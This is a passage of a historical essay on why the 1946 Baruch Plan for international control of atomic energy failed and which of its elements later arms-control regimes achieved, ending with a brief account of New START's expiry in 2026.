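Stalin may also have feared what foreigners would find. The August decree barred every Soviet organisation and individual from demanding information about the atomic programme without special permission. A government that restricted even its own ministries in this way was unlikely to welcome foreign surveyors with radiation detectors. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on Gregg Herken's work, write that Stalin opposed having any foreign missions in the country.

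This makes his cable of 9 November surprising. He was writing in secret to his own foreign minister, with no need to impress anybody, yet he said that atomic control should be constant and that control of ordinary weapons should not. If he had feared atomic inspectors above all, he would probably have wanted the opposite.

Stalin may have been thinking about which country would face more inspection. In November 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so inspectors enforcing a ban would have had much more to do in America. Inspectors of conventional forces would have had more to do on the Soviet side. Stalin had told Baillie that he had 60 divisions in Germany, Austria and eastern Europe, many below strength, and would soon have only 40. Churchill had suggested a much higher number, and permanent inspectors could have found out who was right.

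Stalin also had less to fear from inspectors who answered to the Security Council, where he had a veto. In the same cable he told Molotov to treat his instructions on using the veto as internal, and to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused it. So he could accept "constant" control in principle while expecting to limit it in practice. The inspection Moscow offered in June 1947 fits this reading, because it focused on plants governments had declared.

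The exposure argument is therefore a good explanation of why Stalin refused the American surveys, but it does not show that he refused every kind of inspection. A Soviet offer to let foreigners search for undeclared plants would be strong evidence against the argument, but Moscow made no such offer in these years.

### An agency full of Americans and their friends

Stalin had grounds for distrust well before Baruch's appointment. His personal papers include a secret digest by the Soviet news agency TASS (1945) containing foreign press reports on the American refusal to share technical information about the bomb. In February 1946 he told an audience at the Bolshoi Theatre that war was inevitable as long as imperialism existed. If he believed this, he was unlikely to trust capitalist governments to manage Soviet uranium fairly.

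The best documentary evidence for this explanation is the quota directive of November 1948, which predicted that a control body would become a tool of the British and Americans. But it was written more than two years after Baruch's speech, and after the Berlin blockade had begun. In the autumn of 1946 Stalin and Molotov wanted to put control under the Security Council, which is consistent with distrust of any agency that could outvote them, but they did not discuss who would sit on the control body's board.

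If Stalin refused mainly because he distrusted the majority, an agency in which the Soviet Union and the West had equal votes should have appealed to him more. Nobody formally offered this, so the idea was not tested. The 1948 directive rejected an agency with ownership rights in general, which suggests that he would have refused and that he objected to international ownership whoever ran it.

### Making the monopoly worth less

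In September 1946 Alexander Werth, the Moscow correspondent of the *Sunday Times*, asked Stalin whether the American monopoly on the atomic bomb was one of the main threats to peace. Stalin replied that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war, that the monopoly could not last, and that the use of the bomb would be banned (*Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth*, 1946). The American embassy cabled his answers to Washington on 24 September (Office of the Historian, 1946).

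If Stalin believed that atomic bombs could not decide wars, he had little reason to concede much to get rid of the American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he does not seem to have feared either the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and that he thought he could catch up or make up the difference with conventional forces. But a leader without a bomb has an obvious reason to belittle it in public, whatever he thinks, so what Stalin said in private is better evidence. In November 1945 he told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka that armies, not atomic bombs, decide wars. He may have been trying to steady a nervous ally, but he had no need to impress the American public in that conversation.

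Stalin's spending on the bomb is the main evidence that he took it seriously. Soviet officials called it "Problem Number One", a name they would not have given to a weapon they thought was useless. Stalin could have doubted the bomb's military value in 1946 and still wanted it if he thought that a few bombs could not defeat the Soviet Union then but many might later, or that a great power needed the bomb for its standing. He would have been right about 1946, when the American stockpile was still tiny.

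The monopoly could still have helped Washington politically if it had frightened other governments or Stalin's own colleagues. Holloway argues that Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any such gain. It therefore made sense for him to criticise Baruch's plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative, whether or not he thought agreement was possible or desirable.

The autumn cables support this explanation best. Molotov asked for inspection because the Soviet Union was losing an argument in the newspapers. Stalin's idea of a "Russian-American proposal" would have left the Americans with nothing to attack, and both men agreed to hide that one of their two commissions was temporary. They also managed opinion at home. Smith reported in June that the Soviet press had quoted most of Gromyko's speech but had not yet described Baruch's proposal.

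Molotov also tried to make the monopoly look weaker than it was. TIME's *ATOMIC AGE* quotes him saying that American expansionists put their faith in the secret of the bomb, "even though it has long since ceased to be a secret". The party officials in his audience took this to mean that the Soviet Union had its own bomb, but it did not have one yet. People have sometimes read too much into such remarks. When Molotov promised "atomic energy and many other things, too" in November 1945, some readers took it as a reply to an American general, but a letter in The Spectator (1945) pointed out that the words came from a passage about peaceful reconstruction.

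The desire to deny Washington a political victory explains how Stalin refused better than it explains why, since a government that secretly wanted a deal would also have tried to win the public argument. To judge whether Moscow wanted one, historians would need to see what it said in private. Smith's request for a meeting was one opportunity for a private exchange, and Franklin Lindsay's talk with Sobolev in October was another. Sobolev gave no hint of a hidden willingness to bargain, but this is weak evidence because he may not have known Stalin's intentions.

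### How historians explain it

Most historians who have studied the Soviet side think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Zaidi and Dafoe cite three books for the view that he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945: Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov's *Inside the Kremlin's Cold War* (1996), and Campbell Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008). The books differ more in how they explain that commitment.

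Holloway argues that Stalin refused mainly because he wanted to show that the bomb could not intimidate him and feared that a concession would encourage the Americans to ask for more. If so, the American monopoly made him less willing to compromise, as Stimson had warned Truman in September 1945. Zubok and Pleshakov connect Stalin's foreign policy to both communist ideology and older Russian ambitions for territory and security. On their account, his distrust of Washington predated Hiroshima, and a better atomic offer would not have removed it.

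Craig and Radchenko give the bomb itself a larger role. According to the Rising Powers Initiative, they describe Stalin as sure that the Americans meant to use their new weapon against the Soviet Union and defeat socialism. They also argue that the bomb made partial cooperation useless, because anything less than complete control would protect nobody. According to a review in Times Higher Education, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), they conclude that neither government could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. The reviewer adds that there were "no Henry Stimsons in Moscow".

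The 1 per cent figure should not be taken literally, since no government in 1946 made such a calculation. The reasoning behind it is sound for a world that has banned all atomic bombs. A country that secretly kept ten bombs in such a world would have a monopoly, whereas ten hidden bombs would matter little between two countries with thousands each. But this reasoning applied to both governments, and it would have given even a much more trusting Soviet leader good reason to hesitate. We therefore cannot use it to judge how much Stalin's own character mattered.

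Radchenko's later book, *To Run the World* (2024), draws on a much wider range of Soviet papers and is mainly about ambition and status. Manley (2025), reviewing it for the *Moscow Times*, picks out its refrain, a question from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*: "Am I a trembling creature, or do I have the right?" Radchenko argues that Soviet leaders badly wanted the Americans to recognise them as equals. Baruch's plan would have given Stalin equality at some unknown date, after years in which the United States kept its bombs and foreigners supervised Soviet mines. Building his own bomb would give it to him sooner, without anybody's permission. There is nothing about status in the cables, but Stalin wanted to present a joint "Russian-American" proposal even though ten other countries sat on the UNAEC, which at least fits the idea.

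Recent Russian work has added more about the Soviet atomic programme than about the diplomacy. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), for example, covers it from wartime physics and intelligence to the F-1 reactor and the first bomb. Holloway said in 2018 that the papers Russia had released since his book would change some details but not "the fundamental story".

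Historians can reasonably be confident about the history of the Soviet bomb, because the orders, budgets and deadlines survive. They can be less sure why Stalin refused the plan, because they have inferred his reasons mostly from the same orders and deadlines. They have good evidence that he wanted a bomb and treated the UN talks as a contest for public support, but much less evidence of what he would have done with an offer that left him neither exposed nor outvoted, since he never received one.

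## Was the American offer sincere, and could other terms have worked?

Stalin rejected the plan, so the United States never had to show whether it would keep its commitments. Arguments about whether the offer was sincere often conflate separate issues. The plan's designers may have meant it, but a later government might still have refused to carry it out. Even a government that fully intended to give up its bombs might have had no way to prove this to Moscow.

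### What the plan's makers wanted

Oppenheimer and Lilienthal were almost certainly sincere. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants started from a goal their government had already committed to, and nobody had asked them to examine the arguments for it in detail. But Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that Oppenheimer and Lilienthal thought their plan could work. Oppenheimer later lost hope, and in 1947 he asked Frederick Osborn, by then the US representative on the UNAEC, to withdraw from the talks. This is little evidence of earlier bad faith, since someone who only wanted to embarrass Moscow would have had good reason to keep talking. In *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948), Oppenheimer conceded that the effort had failed.

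Acheson also seems to have been sincere at first. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace 1996) describes him as shaken by Hiroshima and afraid of an arms race. In September 1945 he supported Stimson's proposal to approach Moscow. But by August 1946 he was losing faith in Soviet intentions and urging Truman to stand firm against Soviet demands on Turkey.

Baruch and his advisers are harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe count them among the "realists", who thought mainly in terms of national power and supported international control only weakly. Baruch's circle believed the plan already offered as much as the United States safely could. If Moscow refused, they would rather have no deal and a long American lead than compromise. They would probably have been pleased if Stalin had accepted, but they were not willing to concede much to persuade him.

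Public pressure led Truman to commit the country to international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had asked Moscow for anything in return. Truman was interested enough to have a plan drawn up, but by mid-1946 he had decided that concessions would not restrain the Soviet Union. He did have his own reasons for wanting penalties that could not be vetoed. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he believed that the Second World War could have been avoided if Stimson, as secretary of state, had been able to threaten force when Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931.

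### An afternoon with the generals

On 22 August 1946, ten weeks after Baruch's speech, his delegation met the American members of the Military Staff Committee, which advised the Security Council and was made up of officers from its five permanent members. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation to the Atomic* (1946) are unusually good evidence of American intentions, because the participants were not addressing the public or Moscow.

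Ten weeks after making the offer, the American delegation had not decided whether the United States would destroy its bombs. Admiral Richmond Turner pointed out that the country had made no definite commitment to do so. Most of the public seemed to think it had, a belief Turner considered dangerous. Hancock admitted that the delegation's thinking "had not completely jelled" on whether any bombs should exist anywhere. General George Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Eberstadt doubted that other countries would accept this and suggested that the Americans might hold the bombs at first and a United Nations force later, with destruction at the end. The Carnegie Endowment therefore goes too far when it writes that the United States would "guarantee the elimination of its entire nuclear stockpile" once the Authority could stop others from building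 bombs.

Somebody would also have had to decide when the conditions for giving up the bombs had been met. Hancock expected the treaty to leave this to the Authority. Kenney proposed the Military Staff Committee instead, because it reported to the Security Council, where the United States would keep its veto. Eberstadt, one of Baruch's closest advisers, thought this a very good suggestion, although Baruch had told the world in June that no veto should protect a violator. The delegation did not adopt Kenney's proposal, and Hancock was not ready even to raise it formally.

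Groves estimated that the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. A treaty that came into force at the start of 1947 would have reached its last stage in 1952 at the earliest. By then there would have been one presidential election and two congressional ones, so Truman could not have promised what his successors would do.

Still, the two groups at the meeting seem to have been planning for a real agreement. They discussed ore quotas, the location of large plants and whether warships could have atomic engines, which they would hardly have needed to settle if they had been certain of a refusal. But they were also preparing for one. Groves wanted the negotiations to be so open and patient that everybody would see that Russia had been given every chance. If it still refused, the United States could count on the support of the world, and especially of American scientists,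 for whatever it did next. Hancock said he had carefully avoided the word "compromise" in answering Gromyko and had "no intention whatever" of compromising on basic principles.

The delegation had no second plan. Eberstadt feared that if it produced one, people would conclude that the first had been made unacceptable on purpose. Baruch said he would be interested in another plan only if it was "stronger and better".

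Early in 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought international control was in the American interest, because the country's concentrated industry made it an especially good target for atomic bombs. But they knew of no realistic system of inspection and warned that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They wanted no exchange of information on raw materials for the time being, and wrote that progress "should not be hurried". They also thought a great power working without outside help would need fifteen to twenty years to make a bomb. An officer who believed this would have expected the American monopoly to last until at least 1961, so giving up the bombs in 1952 would have meant losing at least nine years of it.

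Leahy recommended even stricter conditions in *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief of the Army*. He advised Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on making bombs until inspection had proved effective and the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies. The main peace treaty with Japan took effect in 1952, without Soviet participation, and the final settlement with Germany took effect in 1991. Leahy could not have foreseen these delays, but they show that a condition that sounded reasonable in 1946 could have postponed disarmament for decades.

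### Spies, the "secret" and the Senate

Any treaty also needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 33 could have blocked it if all 96 voted. The Republicans won 51 seats in the elections of November 1946, so from January 1947 a treaty would have needed at least 19 Republican votes even with every Democrat in favor. This was possible, since the Senate had approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2. On 12 June 1946, two days before his speech, Baruch described his plan to senators in a secret session. They assured him that Congress would support it, according to the caption of a photograph at the Truman Library. But their assurance applied to the plan he had described. Baruch told the generals in August that Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, who led their parties on foreign policy, had been emphatic about the need for stages, so a version with an early date for disarmament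 would have been much harder to pass.

Public alarm about spies made concessions harder still. In February 1946, while the consultants were writing their plan, news broke that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had been seeking atomic information, and support for international control fell sharply. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, had revealed the ring when he defected the previous September. Somebody in Washington probably leaked the story to influence the debate in Congress over military control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe name Groves as a possible source, along with officials of the FBI or the Justice Department. Groves himself later played down the importance of the spying.

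The story was so alarming partly because many Americans believed a spy could steal a single "atomic secret" and use it to build a bomb. Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was public and that the hard part was industrial. The Joint Chiefs privately agreed, writing that the secret was mostly engineering and management "know how". Groves and other opponents of control still publicly referred to "the secret".

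Americans gave pollsters confused answers in the autumn of 1945. About 70 per cent did not want to share the secret of the bomb, yet 90 per cent thought other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. Only 17 per cent wanted the Security Council to control atomic energy, but 67 per cent wanted the main powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. The pollsters asked about general ideas, several months before either government published a plan. Even so, the agreement most Americans favoured was closer to Gromyko's convention than to Baruch's Authority. The demand for strict safeguards seems to have come more from Congress and the military than from the public.

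Scientists might have pushed for better terms, but the historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that in 1946 they spent far more energy keeping the domestic atomic programme out of military hands than analysing the American plan for the UN.

### What Moscow could see

Even if Truman had intended to carry out every part of the plan, Soviet officials would still have seen a country that kept making bombs, tightened its secrecy laws and gave no date for disarmament. Baruch's speech was heavily conditional. N.Z. Press Association's *Control of Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report sent from New York that day, appeared under the heading "Conditions for giving up information". After Gromyko's reply, Baruch's delegation did not want to reject the Soviet draft openly so early in the talks, so it leaked stories in which "anonymous but reliable sources" said that the Americans could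 not accept it. A government only pretending to negotiate could have done the same things.

Better intelligence would not have reassured Stalin. A spy who obtained the notes of the August meeting could have told him that the Americans had not decided to destroy their bombs and did not intend to compromise. Washington had not yet made a definite promise to disarm, so the Soviet government could not have found out whether it would keep one.

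Moscow made little effort to find out whether the American offer was sincere. Gromyko could have offered to accept the plan in principle in return for a fixed date for giving up the bombs. He would have risked little, since the Soviet Union could still have refused to sign the treaty. Baruch would then have had to propose a date or explain publicly why he could not. Gromyko instead rejected the whole plan in July.

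### How historians judge the offer

Some writers regard the plan as a serious offer that Soviet refusal and the early Cold War destroyed. The preface to Wu's study and the Carnegie Endowment take this view, and David Kearn's 2010 article also treats the plan as a real attempt at atomic disarmament. The detail of the consultants' design and the support of nine other governments are good evidence that the United States wanted the finished system, but much weaker evidence that it would have accepted the risks of the transition.

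Other historians think Baruch designed his version to protect the American monopoly. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon*, argues that American leaders expected the bomb to give them diplomatic power and had little wish to lose that power. Baruch's refusal to bargain supports this argument. Shane Maddock, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, suggests the plan was an "obvious propaganda ploy", which is hard to reconcile with the August meeting. Larry Gerber, writing in 1982, connects the plan to a broader American hope for an open world order that would suit the United States. On this view, American officials could have sincerely thought the plan was fair even though it served their interests.

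Bernstein's 1974 article, "The Quest for Security", argues that neither government was ready to take the risks that the other required. This interpretation probably fits the evidence best, and it explains the deadlock without assuming that either side was lying.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They list the problem of the stages, the conflict between inspection and security, weak support in both countries, growing tension and muddled policymaking. If they are right, removing one or two of these would not have helped much. To illustrate with invented numbers, a deal that faced five independent obstacles, with an even chance of overcoming each, would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. Removing one obstacle would raise that only to about 6 per cent.

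But the obstacles were not independent, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. Distrust made the stages more frightening, inspection more dangerous and political support weaker. If less distrust had raised the chance of overcoming four of the five obstacles from 50 to 80 per cent, the chance of a deal would have been about 20 per cent. Their list also mixes obstacles that could have prevented an agreement by themselves, such as the dispute over surveys, with much less important ones, such as Baruch's vanity.

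Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances might have produced a deal, such as equal military power, leaders who worried far more about an arms race, or a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior position. They cite Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The alternatives below would have required much smaller changes.

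### Stimson's private approach

Stimson wanted to talk to Moscow directly before going to the UN. In direct talks, neither government would have needed to win arguments in public, and the Soviet Union would have faced two other countries instead of a hostile majority. The talks would also have treated Stalin as one of the three leaders who mattered. Stimson did not ask for foreign ownership of Soviet mines.

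But Stimson's proposed covenant had no safeguards against cheating and no punishments for it, and Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea poorly thought out for that reason. The proposal also confused the cabinet, some of whose members thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb. Congress would probably have been at least as alarmed. Britain and especially France took offence when Byrnes negotiated with Moscow in December 1945, and a deal between three powers would have left France out again.

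Stimson's memorandum also came three weeks after Stalin ordered a crash programme. An approach in 1944, as Bohr had wanted, would have come before that order. The United States would still have lost little by approaching Stalin privately in September 1945 to learn whether he was interested. If he had refused, it could have gone to the UN with much the same plan.

### The consultants' plan without Baruch's changes

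If the Americans had presented the Acheson–Lilienthal Report unchanged, they would have avoided the quarrel over punishments and the veto and deprived Gromyko of his easiest objection.

Baruch's changes probably made agreement with Moscow less likely, but the original plan would have had a poor chance too. It also called for surveys and foreign managers and set no date for disarmament, and the consultants had asked for even more control over mines than Baruch did. In 1947 Moscow accepted some majority voting in a control body but still refused international ownership, which suggests that the veto was not the main obstacle. The original plan would also have needed someone else to champion it in the Senate.

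### A mutual halt

If the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped making bombs and fissile material during the talks, Moscow could no longer have complained about American production. But the Americans would have kept the bombs they had, while the Soviet Union would still have had none. Stalin would have had little reason to accept unless the United States also put its existing bombs out of use.

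The Americans would still have had no way to check for secret Soviet work. A halt by the United States alone would have avoided both problems, but Leahy's advice shows how much military opposition Truman would have faced.

### Inspection without ownership

Governments could have kept their own mines and plants and admitted inspectors with a right to search for hidden ones. This would have removed the fear that foreigners would run part of the Soviet economy and satisfied countries such as India that disliked international ownership. But Moscow would still have faced searches, which it feared for military reasons, and governments would still have had national plants that they could quickly turn to making bombs.

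A stricter version could have dealt with those plants by closing them. If every country had agreed to run no large reactor or enrichment plant for, say, ten years, any such plant would have been a clear violation, just as under the Authority, and nobody would have needed to own anything in another country. The world would have lost little electricity, since useful atomic power was still far off. But the United States would have had to shut Hanford and Oak Ridge, and inspectors would still have had to search the Soviet Union for secret plants.

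American officials did not want to begin with a modest agreement. *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. Franklin A. Lindsay* (1946) records that Acheson agreed in November 1946 that there was "no advantage in bringing up the easy questions first". This made sense if the aim was to find out quickly whether a full agreement was possible, but it meant the two governments never had a small success to build on.

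A few writers suggested force instead. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or see its atomic plants bombed. The Americans did not know where most of those plants were, and an attack would probably have started a general war in which Soviet armies overran much of Europe. An Authority imposed this way would also have depended on the cooperation of a government that had just submitted to a threat.

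### Was any deal possible?

The case that a deal was possible rests partly on how far Moscow moved between 1946 and 1952. It went from dismissing inspection to accepting it on a continuing basis, and it stopped insisting that the ban come first. The Americans made no comparable move on the timing of disarmament. They never offered a date, a halt or an equal share of votes in the Authority, so nobody knows how Stalin would have responded to any of these. They also had so few bombs in 1946 that they could have given up their monopoly without losing much materially. Chace thinks the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded.

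However, the Soviet concessions came slowly, the last of them after the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The Americans thought inspectors had to be free to search for secret plants, and none of the concessions gave them that freedom. The Department of Energy judges that the plan was already dead by early 1947, before most of these concessions. It also seems unlikely that even a successful atomic agreement would have settled the disputes over Germany and eastern Europe.

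The case that no terms could have worked rests on how many parties had to accept them. The Joint Chiefs wanted thorough inspections and thought 99 per cent was not enough, while Stalin, who was already building a bomb, would accept only limited ones. The United States also had to disarm early enough to convince Moscow without losing the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. No proposal from either side came close to meeting all these demands. Better diplomacy could have reduced the disagreements over dates and votes, but probably not the one over inspections.

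So an agreement to abolish atomic bombs was very unlikely on any terms available in 1946. A smaller agreement, such as a short American halt in return for visits to a few declared Soviet sites, had a better chance because neither government would have staked its security on it. It would not have prevented the Soviet bomb, but it could have shown each government whether the other kept small promises before either had to rely on a broader agreement.

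## Which parts of the plan were later achieved, and under what conditions?

No government has ever handed its dangerous atomic work to an international authority. But an international agency now inspects civil atomic plants in most countries, and for most of the years from 1988 to 2020 American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile bases. Governments reached agreement on these inspections by dropping some of the demands of 1946, and in some cases only after circumstances had changed.

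### Inspection in place of ownership

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Governments with fissile material would give some of it to the agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. He did not ask anyone to give up mines, plants or bombs. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* shows that the Americans talked to Moscow alone before bringing in other countries, as Stimson had wanted to do in 1945. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957.

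The Soviet Union was sceptical of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first. According to David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), it did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful use of atomic energy around the world. It came to see the agency as a source of political influence and scientific contacts, and pressed for the agency to have close ties with the UN. It also supported India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards. These countries feared a world of atomic "haves" and "have-nots", as the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* puts it.

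The Soviet Union risked very little by joining. The agency could inspect only projects that it had helped or that governments had placed under its supervision, so Moscow did not have to admit any inspectors. This limit on inspections probably did more than any change in Soviet attitudes to make agreement possible.

Governments own the material that the IAEA inspects. They declare what they have and keep accounts, which inspectors check by taking measurements, fitting seals and installing cameras. The agency tries to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Measurement error is still a problem, as it was in 1946. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of only 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, so the agency also keeps inspectors on site.

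Undeclared plants have been a more serious problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium, partly with magnetic separators like those at Oak Ridge. Some of the work took place at a site the IAEA regularly visited. In 1997 the agency drew up an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Even so, an Iranian opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

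Under the present rules a country may enrich uranium if it declares the plant and admits inspectors. Governments have therefore spent more than twenty years arguing about what Iran intends to do with its plants, the kind of argument that Lilienthal's consultants hoped to avoid.

The IAEA also settled the quarrel over the veto, using an arrangement that was possible in 1946. No country has a veto on its 35-member board, where 13 seats go to countries with advanced atomic technology. The board can report a violator to the Security Council, whose permanent members can still block punishment. This procedure worked against Iran, which came under UN sanctions after the board reported it, but nobody has tried it against a permanent member.

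### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to keep their bombs. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they received recognition of their right to peaceful atomic energy and a promise of help with it. All members, including those with bombs, also agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty set no date.

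Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as under the American plan of 1946, the countries without bombs had to make their main concession first. Nearly every country eventually joined, even though the treaty's promise of disarmament was vaguer than Baruch's. Many had no realistic prospect of building a bomb or had a powerful ally to protect them, and they gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build one.

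The countries most determined to have a bomb joined the treaty late or not at all. France and China joined only in 1992, decades after their first tests, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Summerscales is therefore wrong that the treaty legitimised the Indian and Pakistani programmes. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. So the treaty's success does not suggest that better terms would have persuaded Stalin, who already had a crash programme.

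The Soviet Union gained a good deal from the treaty, which helped keep West Germany from getting a bomb and did not require the Soviets to open their own plants to inspection. The Soviet government first allowed IAEA inspections in 1985, at a few civilian plants that it chose.

### Where an international body does own the material

Six western European countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957. Under its treaty, the Community owns all civil fissile material in the member countries. However, a company or government that has lawfully acquired the material may use it without limit, so Euratom's ownership is largely a legal title. Euratom also has inspectors, and it can put a company that breaks the rules under outside management for up to four months, as it did to a German fuel company in 1990.

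The members could accept this because they gave up little. They kept their plants, and the treaty exempted material for military use, so France could still test a bomb in 1960. They were also allies, and none had reason to fear that the others' inspectors were choosing bombing targets.

The IAEA owns a reserve of uranium fuel in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2017 and received its first uranium in 2019. It can hold up to 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor. A country that accepts inspection can buy from the reserve if its usual supplier cuts it off for political reasons. The uranium contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, so the consultants would have called it denatured. The reserve is meant to give countries less reason to build enrichment plants, but no country has to give up the right to build them.

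Neither Euratom nor the fuel reserve stops governments from running dangerous plants of their own, as the Authority proposed in 1946 would have done. They show that a common body can own fissile material and keep proper accounts of it, which some people in 1946 might have doubted, but they don't show that rivals would let such a body take their plants away.

### Counting what satellites could see

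The superpowers spent decades looking for limits they could check without entering each other's territory. In talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections a year and the United States wanted at least seven. They couldn't agree, so in 1963 they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground.

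Satellites then made Soviet secrecy much less valuable. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all earlier American spy plane flights combined. By the mid-1960s the Americans were using satellites to make the map of targets that Vyshinsky had feared in 1948, so Moscow gave away less by agreeing to be watched. The Soviet Union also had its own satellites.

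The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced a limit on long-range missile launchers in 1972. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. They could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but not the warheads on the missiles inside. A silo counted the same whether its missile carried one warhead or three, and both sides added thousands of warheads while keeping to the limits.

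The main agreements, by date of signing, were these:

| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | It ran out in 1977, though both sides said they would keep to it |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Satellites, visits to listed sites, and inspectors posted at one factory in each country | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it |
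| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side | Similar methods, with more types of visit | It ran out in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads on each side | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 visits a year | It ran out in February 2026 |

### Letting the inspectors in

In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Over the next three and a half years the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Utah. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1986 to inspections of large military exercises, but it had never let foreigners this far into its weapons industry.

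The INF treaty resembled the consultants' design in one respect. It banned the whole class of missile, so a single one found anywhere would have been a violation. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, though. American officials had earlier proposed visits at short notice almost anywhere, but they lost enthusiasm once the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree, partly because they had secrets of their own to protect. The treaty also let each side keep the warheads from the missiles it destroyed, so the question that Ralph Harry of Australia had asked in 1946 about the material inside the bombs remained open.

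Three things had changed since 1946. American and Soviet nuclear forces were now roughly equal. Each country also had enough weapons in submarines and protected silos to retaliate after a surprise attack, so cheating was much less dangerous. If the Soviet Union had hidden 50 of its banned missiles, the United States would still have had thousands of warheads to strike back with. Finally, Gorbachev wanted to cut the cost of the arms race and was less afraid of foreigners than his predecessors had been.

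The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal and could both retaliate by the early 1970s, about fifteen years before the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection. Equality and the ability to retaliate were therefore not enough by themselves, and the change in Soviet politics was probably necessary. Nobody can tell from this one case whether Gorbachev would have admitted inspectors if only the Americans had had bombs.

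In all these agreements each superpower kept most of its weapons. A few countries have given up all of theirs. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the IAEA later checked its records and plants. But South Africa had no rival trying to catch up. No government has given up sole possession of a decisive weapon while a rival was working to build one, which is what the Baruch Plan would eventually have required of the United States.

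### Inspections in 2026

Russia and the United States stopped inspecting each other's nuclear forces during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia formally halted the visits in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that both governments promised to keep to the treaty's limits, but without visits neither could fully check that the other was doing so. The two sides' forces were still roughly equal, so this case too suggests that inspection depends heavily on politics.

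New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement, but Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Washington wanted a new agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Kroenig and Marine's *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (2026) points out that the world has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

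On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would cut his own by 2,000. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, so the dispute is again partly about who should move first. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi neither repeated nor withdrew this condition at Shenzhen.

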